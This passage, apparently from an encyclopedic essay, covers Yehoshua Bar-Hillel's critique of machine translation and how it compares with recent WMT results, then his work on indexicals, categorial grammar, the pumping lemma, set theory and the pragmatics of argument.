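In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US government agencies had set up to review the field, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that no useful system was in prospect. Like Bar-Hillel, the committee recommended developing machine aids for translators. Most American funding for machine translation then ended.

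The committee must have known Bar-Hillel's views, because two of its members, David Hays of RAND and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had led groups that he reviewed in 1958, and Oettinger had lent him unpublished reports on Soviet work. But it argued mainly from the cost, quality and supply of translations, and its case did not depend on his argument about the word "pen". He may have made people more willing to accept that case, but there is no good reason to think he caused the committee to make it.

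In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* (1971), Bar-Hillel still held that the attempt to match a good human translator had reached a dead end, and that researchers were roughly back where they had started nineteen years earlier, though with fewer illusions. But he now admitted that he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". The same translation may satisfy one reader but not another, or satisfy the same reader in one situation but not another. Poor output might become adequate if the reader could ask the computer questions about it. He wanted researchers to test every program on its users immediately and let those users decide how much quality to trade for speed.

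This concession considerably weakens the earlier argument. Once the standard of quality depends on how a translation will be used, a few misread sentences rule out full automation only where even a rare mistake would be serious.

### How the argument has fared

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual comparison in which people judge translations by machines and by professional translators, usually without anyone correcting the machines' output. In most of the 2025 tests, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translations were in the top group for only six of the fifteen language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for fourteen of sixteen, and in ten of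 those it equalled or beat the human translators. Some of the scores:

| Language pair | Best machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations had not been edited as thoroughly as a published book or a sworn translation, and that the annotators' tastes may have affected the scores. The first point matters little here, because Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of an ordinary professional translator. By that standard, fully automatic high-quality translation now exists for a number of language pairs, including English to Russian, the reverse of the direction most of his American colleagues worked on.

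The sentence about the pen is no longer much of a test, because so many textbooks quote it that a language model's training text is likely to include both the sentence and the answer. Computer scientists have since built large sets of similar puzzles, called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. As with the inkstand and the pen, the surrounding words hardly help, and the reader needs to know something about sizes. By 2019, programs built on language models were solving over 90 per cent of the original set. Some of that success may have come from accidental clues in the wording, so it is weaker evidence than the translation results, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen".

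Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takks knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that somebody would have to compile that knowledge into a universal encyclopedia. Language models acquire much of it by learning to predict words in enormous quantities of text. He had said that a machine would have to be able to learn, and these models do. But they learn from statistics about language, which he had warned his colleagues not to overestimate.

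The results for 2026 are less favourable to machines. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human judgements for sixteen language pairs and found that translations made from scratch by people came first overall. Such translations existed for only six of the pairs, so people and machines were not always translating the same texts, and the ranking does not settle which is better. Machine output corrected by people, the arrangement Bar-Hillel recommended, came second when every document counted equally, but eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every segment counted equally.

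Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or a screenshot. Errors in the automatic transcripts of the videos may explain part of the gap. But the annotators also judged these translations against the video or image, which a system working from the words alone does not have. Here too the words are not enough, although the missing knowledge is about a particular scene and could not come from an encyclopedia.

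Machine translation is worst for languages with little written material. Kocmi and colleagues found the 2025 translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, largely unusable, and the systems often produced Swahili instead. The best system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6. This suggests a problem with the human translation or the judging as well, so the scores are weak evidence of how far machines lag behind people.

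His warning about fluent mistakes has held up well, particularly where software does the checking. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate the same documents and used automatic quality measures to pick the best version of each. Of the 198 versions picked for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Any Kazakh reader would notice that, but a wrong name is harder to spot. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested measures that score a machine's output by comparing it with a human translation. They swapped names in the human version, for instance changing a painting by Vicente Siso into one by Pablo Picasso. This should lower the score, but with the two most robust measures, the score rose in about a quarter of cases.

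## What did he contribute to logic and the philosophy of language in Jerusalem?

Bar-Hillel taught at the Hebrew University from 1953 until his death in September 1975. He became professor of logic and philosophy of science in 1961 and joined the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities in 1963. Sources differ about his highest international office. According to Stroll's *Bar-Hillel, Yehoshua*, he was president of the International Union of History and Philosophy of Science in 1967. Other accounts say that he headed one part of it, the Division for Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science, from 1966 to 1969. The second version is safer, since the division covered his own field and he ran a symposium at its 1967 Amsterdam congress.

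### Sentences that depend on their speaker

In 1954 Bar-Hillel published "Indexical Expressions" in the British journal *Mind*, on the topic he had discussed with Carnap three years earlier. "Ice floats on water" is true no matter who says it, or where or when, but "I am hungry" may be true when Greg says it and false when Molly does, or when Greg says it again after lunch.

This is a problem for logicians because contradiction and implication depend on what is true or false. If Greg says "I am hungry" and Molly says "I am not hungry", the two sentences look contradictory, yet both may be true. If Molly instead tells Greg "You are not hungry", she does contradict him, though neither sentence is the other with "not" added. A rule based only on the symbols and their order, as in Carnap's *Logical Syntax*, gets both cases wrong.

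According to *Bar-Hillel, Y*, Bar-Hillel argued that classical logic has no place for sentences with indexicals. Such sentences are very common in ordinary language. Even the past tense in "Greg was hungry" makes the truth of the sentence depend on when somebody says it. One could confine logic to sentences such as "Greg is hungry at noon on 3 May 1954", but that would leave out much of ordinary language.

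Others had studied indexicals before Bar-Hillel. The American philosopher Charles Peirce introduced the term "indexical", and in the 1940s Reichenbach analysed "I" as "the person who utters this token", a token being one particular string of sounds or marks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* gives an objection by the American philosopher David Kaplan. Suppose Greg says, "If nobody had uttered this 'I', I would not exist." On Reichenbach's analysis, he means that if nobody had uttered the token, the person who utters it would not exist, which seems to be true by logic alone. But what Greg says is false, because he would still have existed if he had kept quiet.

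The American logician Richard Montague attached the missing information to the sentence. In *Problems of linguistic semantics from the standpoint of the philosophy and methodology of language*, a lecture he gave in Bonn in 1972, Bar-Hillel (1974) explains that Montague worked with pairs, each made up of a sentence and an index that lists the speaker, audience, time and place. Greg's and Molly's remarks have different indexes, so they do not contradict each other.

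Kaplan later distinguished two kinds of meaning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* calls character and content. The character of "I" is a rule, the same for everyone, that picks out the speaker. The content of "I" is Greg when Greg uses it and Molly when Molly does. On this account, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every context in which its premises are true, provided the context stays the same throughout.

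The distinction also explains the sentence "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, even though Greg could have been somewhere else when he said it. For Kaplan, the sentence's character guarantees its truth, while its content on a given occasion is an ordinary fact that could have been otherwise. An index that combines any speaker with any place does not guarantee the sentence's truth, because it allows combinations in which the speaker is not at the place.

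Kaplan's theory has dominated the subject ever since. Bar-Hillel had shown how general the problem was, but he left others to develop the logic. He also wrote a four-page paper, *Can indexical sentences stand in logical relations?*, which he included in his 1970 essay collection.

### The exchange with Chomsky

Also in 1954, Bar-Hillel published "Logical Syntax and Semantics" in the linguistics journal *Language*. He was answering Zellig Harris, who wanted to study language through distribution, meaning the surroundings in which each expression occurs. Bar-Hillel accepted that distribution might be enough to discover how sentences in a language are built, but denied that it could show which sentences follow from which.

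"Is taller than" and "is next to" have much the same distribution, since both fit between the names of two people. But if Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl, and the same inference fails for "is next to". Bar-Hillel told linguists that Carnap and the Polish logician Alfred Tarski had methods for stating such rules, and that linguists were ignoring these methods to their own loss.

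Noam Chomsky, a young linguist who had studied with Harris, replied in the same journal in 1955. He did not object to linguists studying meaning or inference, but he did not believe that logic would help them. Carnap could simply decide that "taller than" works this way because he was designing the language, whereas a linguist has to find out whether English has the rule. Adding the rule to a list does not show how to find that out.

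Carnap had also left it to convention whether a language's rules of inference include the laws of physics. If they do, "This dry twig will burn" might follow from "This dry twig will be thrust into the fire". Chomsky wanted to know where the meaning of the words stops and knowledge of the world begins, and Carnap's theory gave him no way to tell. In *On the history of the question of whether natural language is “illogical”*, Partee (2013) summarizes Chomsky's reply as saying that the logicians' artificial languages were too unlike natural ones for the logicians' methods to be useful.

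Chomsky had the stronger argument in 1955. Carnap himself had written three years earlier that his account of meaning was for constructed languages, and that natural languages raised quite different problems. But Chomsky was judging the logic of the time, which Montague later changed.

The sentence "Every man walks" shows how. Bertrand Russell's standard translation is "for every *x*, if *x* is a man, then *x* walks", in which no single part means "every man". This made English grammar look like a poor guide to logic. Montague let "every man" stand for the collection of all properties that every man has, and the sentence is true if walking is one of them. "John" can stand for the collection of John's properties. "John" and "every man", which fill the same place in an English sentence, then also have the same kind of meaning.

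Partee thinks this did much to refute the view that ordinary language has no logic. It supports Bar-Hillel's hope for cooperation, but not his claim that the tools were ready, because logicians only began to develop the general theory of quantifiers (words such as "every" and "most") in the late 1950s.

Some disagreements between the two sides remained after Montague's success. Lenci and Sandu (2023), in *Logic and Linguistics in the Twentieth Century*, point out that Chomsky wanted principles that explain what speakers know and how people can acquire a language. Montague saw no important difference between natural and formal languages. In his Bonn lecture, Bar-Hillel called that view "far too extreme", although he refused to recognize any substantial barrier between logicians and linguists.

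By then he had long admired Chomsky. In his 1962 lectures, Bar-Hillel credited Chomsky's publications with "a degree of rigor and testability" previously unknown in linguistics, praise similar to what he had given Carnap's early articles. He now explained Carnap's small influence on linguists by saying that logical syntax had dealt too much with deduction and too little with how sentences are formed. According to *Bar-Hillel, Y*, he combined the two men's ideas by keeping Carnap's use of formal systems to present scientific theories and adopting Chomsky's conception of language as something represented in the speaker's mind.

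### What a grammar can generate

Chomsky had also given Bar-Hillel a new way to ask how powerful his own categorial grammar was. A context-free grammar starts from the symbol *s*, for "sentence", and has rules that replace a single symbol with a string, regardless of the symbols around it. With the rules *s* → *n v*, *n* → "Paul" and *v* → "lied", it generates "Paul lied". Bar-Hillel's grammar works in the opposite direction, from the words to *s*. He conjectured that the two kinds of grammar describe exactly the same languages.

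One half of this is easy to see. In categorial grammar, "lied" has the category *s*/(*n*) because it forms a sentence when a name stands on its left. The corresponding context-free rules replace *s* with *n* followed by *s*/(*n*), and *s*/(*n*) with "lied". A finite word list needs only finitely many such rules.

The other half is harder to prove, because many context-free rules contain no words to attach a category to. If every rule had the form *A* → *wBC*, with a word *w* at the front, one could give *w* the category A/[B][C], which needs a *B* and a *C* on its right. The difficulty is rewriting an arbitrary grammar in some such form without changing the sentences it generates. Haim Gaifman, a mathematician in Bar-Hillel's Jerusalem group, proved the conjecture in 1959, and he and Bar-Hillel published the result with Eli Shamir in 1960. Gaifman also showed that categorial grammars can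 still generate all the same languages when every category must take its missing parts from the same side.

The equivalence concerns only which strings count as sentences, so two equivalent grammars may still divide a sentence into different phrases. It also means that if context-free grammars cannot generate a string pattern, categorial grammars cannot either. A year later, the group published a way to find such patterns.

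### The pumping lemma

The result appeared in *On formal properties of simple phrase structure grammars* (1961), by Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir. It is now a standard part of computer science courses, usually under the name "pumping lemma". For every context-free language there is a number *p* such that one can cut any of its strings with at least *p* symbols into five pieces, *uvwxy*, where:

- *v* and *x* are not both empty;
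- *vwx* has at most *p* symbols;
- *uvⁱwxⁱy* also belongs to the language for every *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

One can drop *v* and *x*, or repeat them together as often as one likes, and the resulting string is still in the language. For example, the rules *s* → *ab* and *s* → *asb* generate all the strings aⁿbⁿ, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. In aaabbb, one can take the last a as *v* and the first b as *x*, with nothing between them. Repeating both gives aaaabbbb, which still has as many a's as b's.

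The proof uses the tree that records how the rules produced a string. If no rule replaces a symbol with more than *k* symbols, a tree with *h* levels of replacement ends in at most *kʰ* symbols, as the University of Scranton's *CMPS 260* course notes show. A long string therefore needs a tall tree, and in a tall enough tree some path down must pass through the same replaceable symbol twice, because the grammar has only finitely many such symbols. Whatever grew from the upper occurrence could also have grown from the lower one, and each such substitution adds another *v* and another *x* to the string.

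The lemma shows that no context-free grammar generates exactly the strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which have equal numbers of three letters. If one did, the lemma would apply to the string with *p* of each letter. The piece *vwx* has at most *p* symbols, so it cannot contain both an a and a c, because all *p* of the b's lie between them. Repeating *v* and *x* therefore makes the string longer but leaves the number of a's or the number of c's at *p*. The three numbers are no longer equal, so the new string is outside the language, which contradicts the lemma.

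Agha and Viswanathan give the intuition in their lecture slides. A machine for context-free languages uses a stack as its memory and can remove only the top item. It can store the a's and remove one for each b, but then it has no count left to compare with the c's.

*Pumping lemma for context-free languages* notes that some languages satisfy the lemma although they are not context-free, so the lemma can only prove that a language is not context-free. The same source notes that Stephen Scheinberg had used an earlier version in 1960 to do this for one particular language.

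The method also applies to human languages. The Jerusalem group had also proved that if one takes a context-free language and keeps only the strings that fit a finite-state pattern (one that a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can recognize), the result is still context-free. In 1985 the American computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this to pick out certain Swiss German sentences in which a series of nouns precedes a series of verbs, and each verb determines the case of its own noun. The number of nouns in each case has to match the number of verbs that require that case, in a pattern that the pumping lemma rules out for context-free languages, so Swiss German is not context-free.

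In 1962 Bar-Hillel called it "almost, but not quite, certain" that context-free grammars could not describe natural languages. He thought it mattered more for machine translation that even a tolerable approximation of a language by such a grammar would need so many complicated rules that nobody could write them. Most programs for analysing sentences nevertheless used grammars of this kind.

His group also found questions about context-free grammars that no computer program can answer in every case, such as whether two grammars have any sentence in common. The proof relies on a domino puzzle by the logician Emil Post. Each type of domino has one string of letters on its top half and another on its bottom half, and the player must lay a row in which the top halves and the bottom halves spell out the same string. Post had shown that no general procedure decides whether a given set of dominoes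 has a solution.

One grammar can generate every possible top line together with a list of the dominoes used, and another can do the same for the bottom lines. The two grammars have a string in common exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always detect a common string could also solve Post's puzzle. For similar reasons, no program can always tell whether two context-free grammars generate the same language.

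### Do sets exist?

Bar-Hillel's other large project in logic was *Foundations of Set Theory* (1958), which he wrote with his former teacher Fraenkel. It starts from the contradictions he had studied for his master's thesis. In the best known, Russell's, the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself if and only if it does not. The book compares the main ways of rebuilding mathematics to avoid such contradictions. These include axioms that restrict which sets exist, Russell's theory of types, which arranges objects in levels, and the intuitionists' demand that mathematicians construct whatever they say exists.

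Fraenkel and Bar-Hillel disagreed about whether mathematical objects exist. Stroll describes Fraenkel as a Platonist, someone who believes that they exist independently of us, and says that Bar-Hillel granted them only a "pseudo-existence". That sounds like the position of Carnap, who held that "There is a prime number between 5 and 10" is true by the rules of arithmetic, but that asking whether numbers really exist, apart from those rules, is at most a way of asking whether to adopt the language of numbers.

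The difference matters when the axioms leave a question open. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, conjectured that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. In 1963 the American mathematician Paul Cohen completed the proof that the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms. A Platonist can say that the conjecture is still either true or false, and that the axioms are incomplete. On a view like Carnap's, there is nothing further to discover, and mathematicians may choose whichever additional axiom serves them best. The revised edition, with Azriel Levy as a third author, appeared in 1973, after Fraenkel's death.

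### Arguments in ordinary language

At the Amsterdam congress in 1967, Bar-Hillel challenged his audience to name one serious argument in ordinary language whose validity anyone had successfully tested with formal logic. He thought it a scandal that logicians had neglected the task for so long. In *Argumentation in pragmatic languages* (1970), he blamed the poor state of the subject on a failure to see how far such languages depend on context, both the surrounding words and the situation outside the text.

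If someone says, "The last bus goes at eleven, so we should leave," a listener can't judge the argument without knowing who "we" are, what time it is and whether anybody has a car. A logician could write down the missing premises, but the rules of logic do not determine which ones the speaker was relying on. The example of the pen and the playpen raises a similar problem, since readers there also supply what the author left out.

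Other philosophers were becoming dissatisfied with logic textbooks at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes how Howard Kahane based a 1971 textbook on arguments from newspapers, advertisements and political campaigns, whereas earlier authors had often invented their examples. Kahane wrote for students who wanted to assess arguments, while Bar-Hillel wanted a theory of how context contributes to them.

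In 1970 he brought logicians, linguists and philosophers together for a working symposium on pragmatics, and he edited its proceedings as *Pragmatics of Natural Languages* (1971). In "Out of the Pragmatic Wastebasket" (1971), he warned linguists not to force facts about language use into their theories of syntax and semantics just because they had nowhere else to put them.

He reviewed the relations between logic and linguistics again in the Bonn lecture. He recalled that one dispute at Amsterdam had been whether the logical form of a sentence belongs to the sentence as people say it or to its deep structure, Chomsky's term for the underlying form from which grammatical rules derive the spoken one. Some linguists hoped that deep structure was logical form. Partee illustrates a problem with this idea using Chomsky's 1965 theory, in which the deep structure of "Everyone wants to win" was roughly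 "Everyone wants everyone to win", which means something quite different.

Montague had argued in Amsterdam for working directly with the spoken sentence. Bar-Hillel observed that Montague's own practice was less direct, since Montague added indexes and did not object to translating sentences into a special logical language. In 1972 Bar-Hillel reported no agreement about deep structure, and he expected the "chaos in linguistic semantics" to get worse. But he also thought one could hardly tell any longer from a paper's content whether a logician or a linguist had written it.

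He regretted stopping work on categorial grammar in 1953. His new teaching duties were one reason he stopped, but he had also found constructions that his method could not handle. His rules cancelled only adjacent expressions, but in "John called his girl friend up", a phrase that could be any length separates "called" from "up". Words such as "unfortunately" were also a problem because they can appear almost anywhere in a sentence. Chomsky's transformations, rules that rearrange whole structures, would have dealt with both problems, but Chomsky introduced them a year later and combined them with a different type of grammar.

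Several philosophers, including David Lewis, had now added transformations to categorial grammar, and Bar-Hillel expected this to bring logicians and linguists together. He called the effort to remove the barriers between the two disciplines "my crusade of nearly twenty years' duration". The categories of categorial grammar are well suited to a theory of meaning. For example, "lied" can have the category s/(n), which means that it combines with a name to form a sentence. Its meaning can then be a function that takes a person and gives "true" or "false". The structure of the sentence shows how to work out whether it is true from the meanings of its words.

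Some of Bar-Hillel's students continued the work on language. Asa Kasher became a specialist in pragmatics and edited Bar-Hillel's memorial volume. Avishai Margalit wrote on meaning and metaphor before turning to political philosophy, for which he is now better known.
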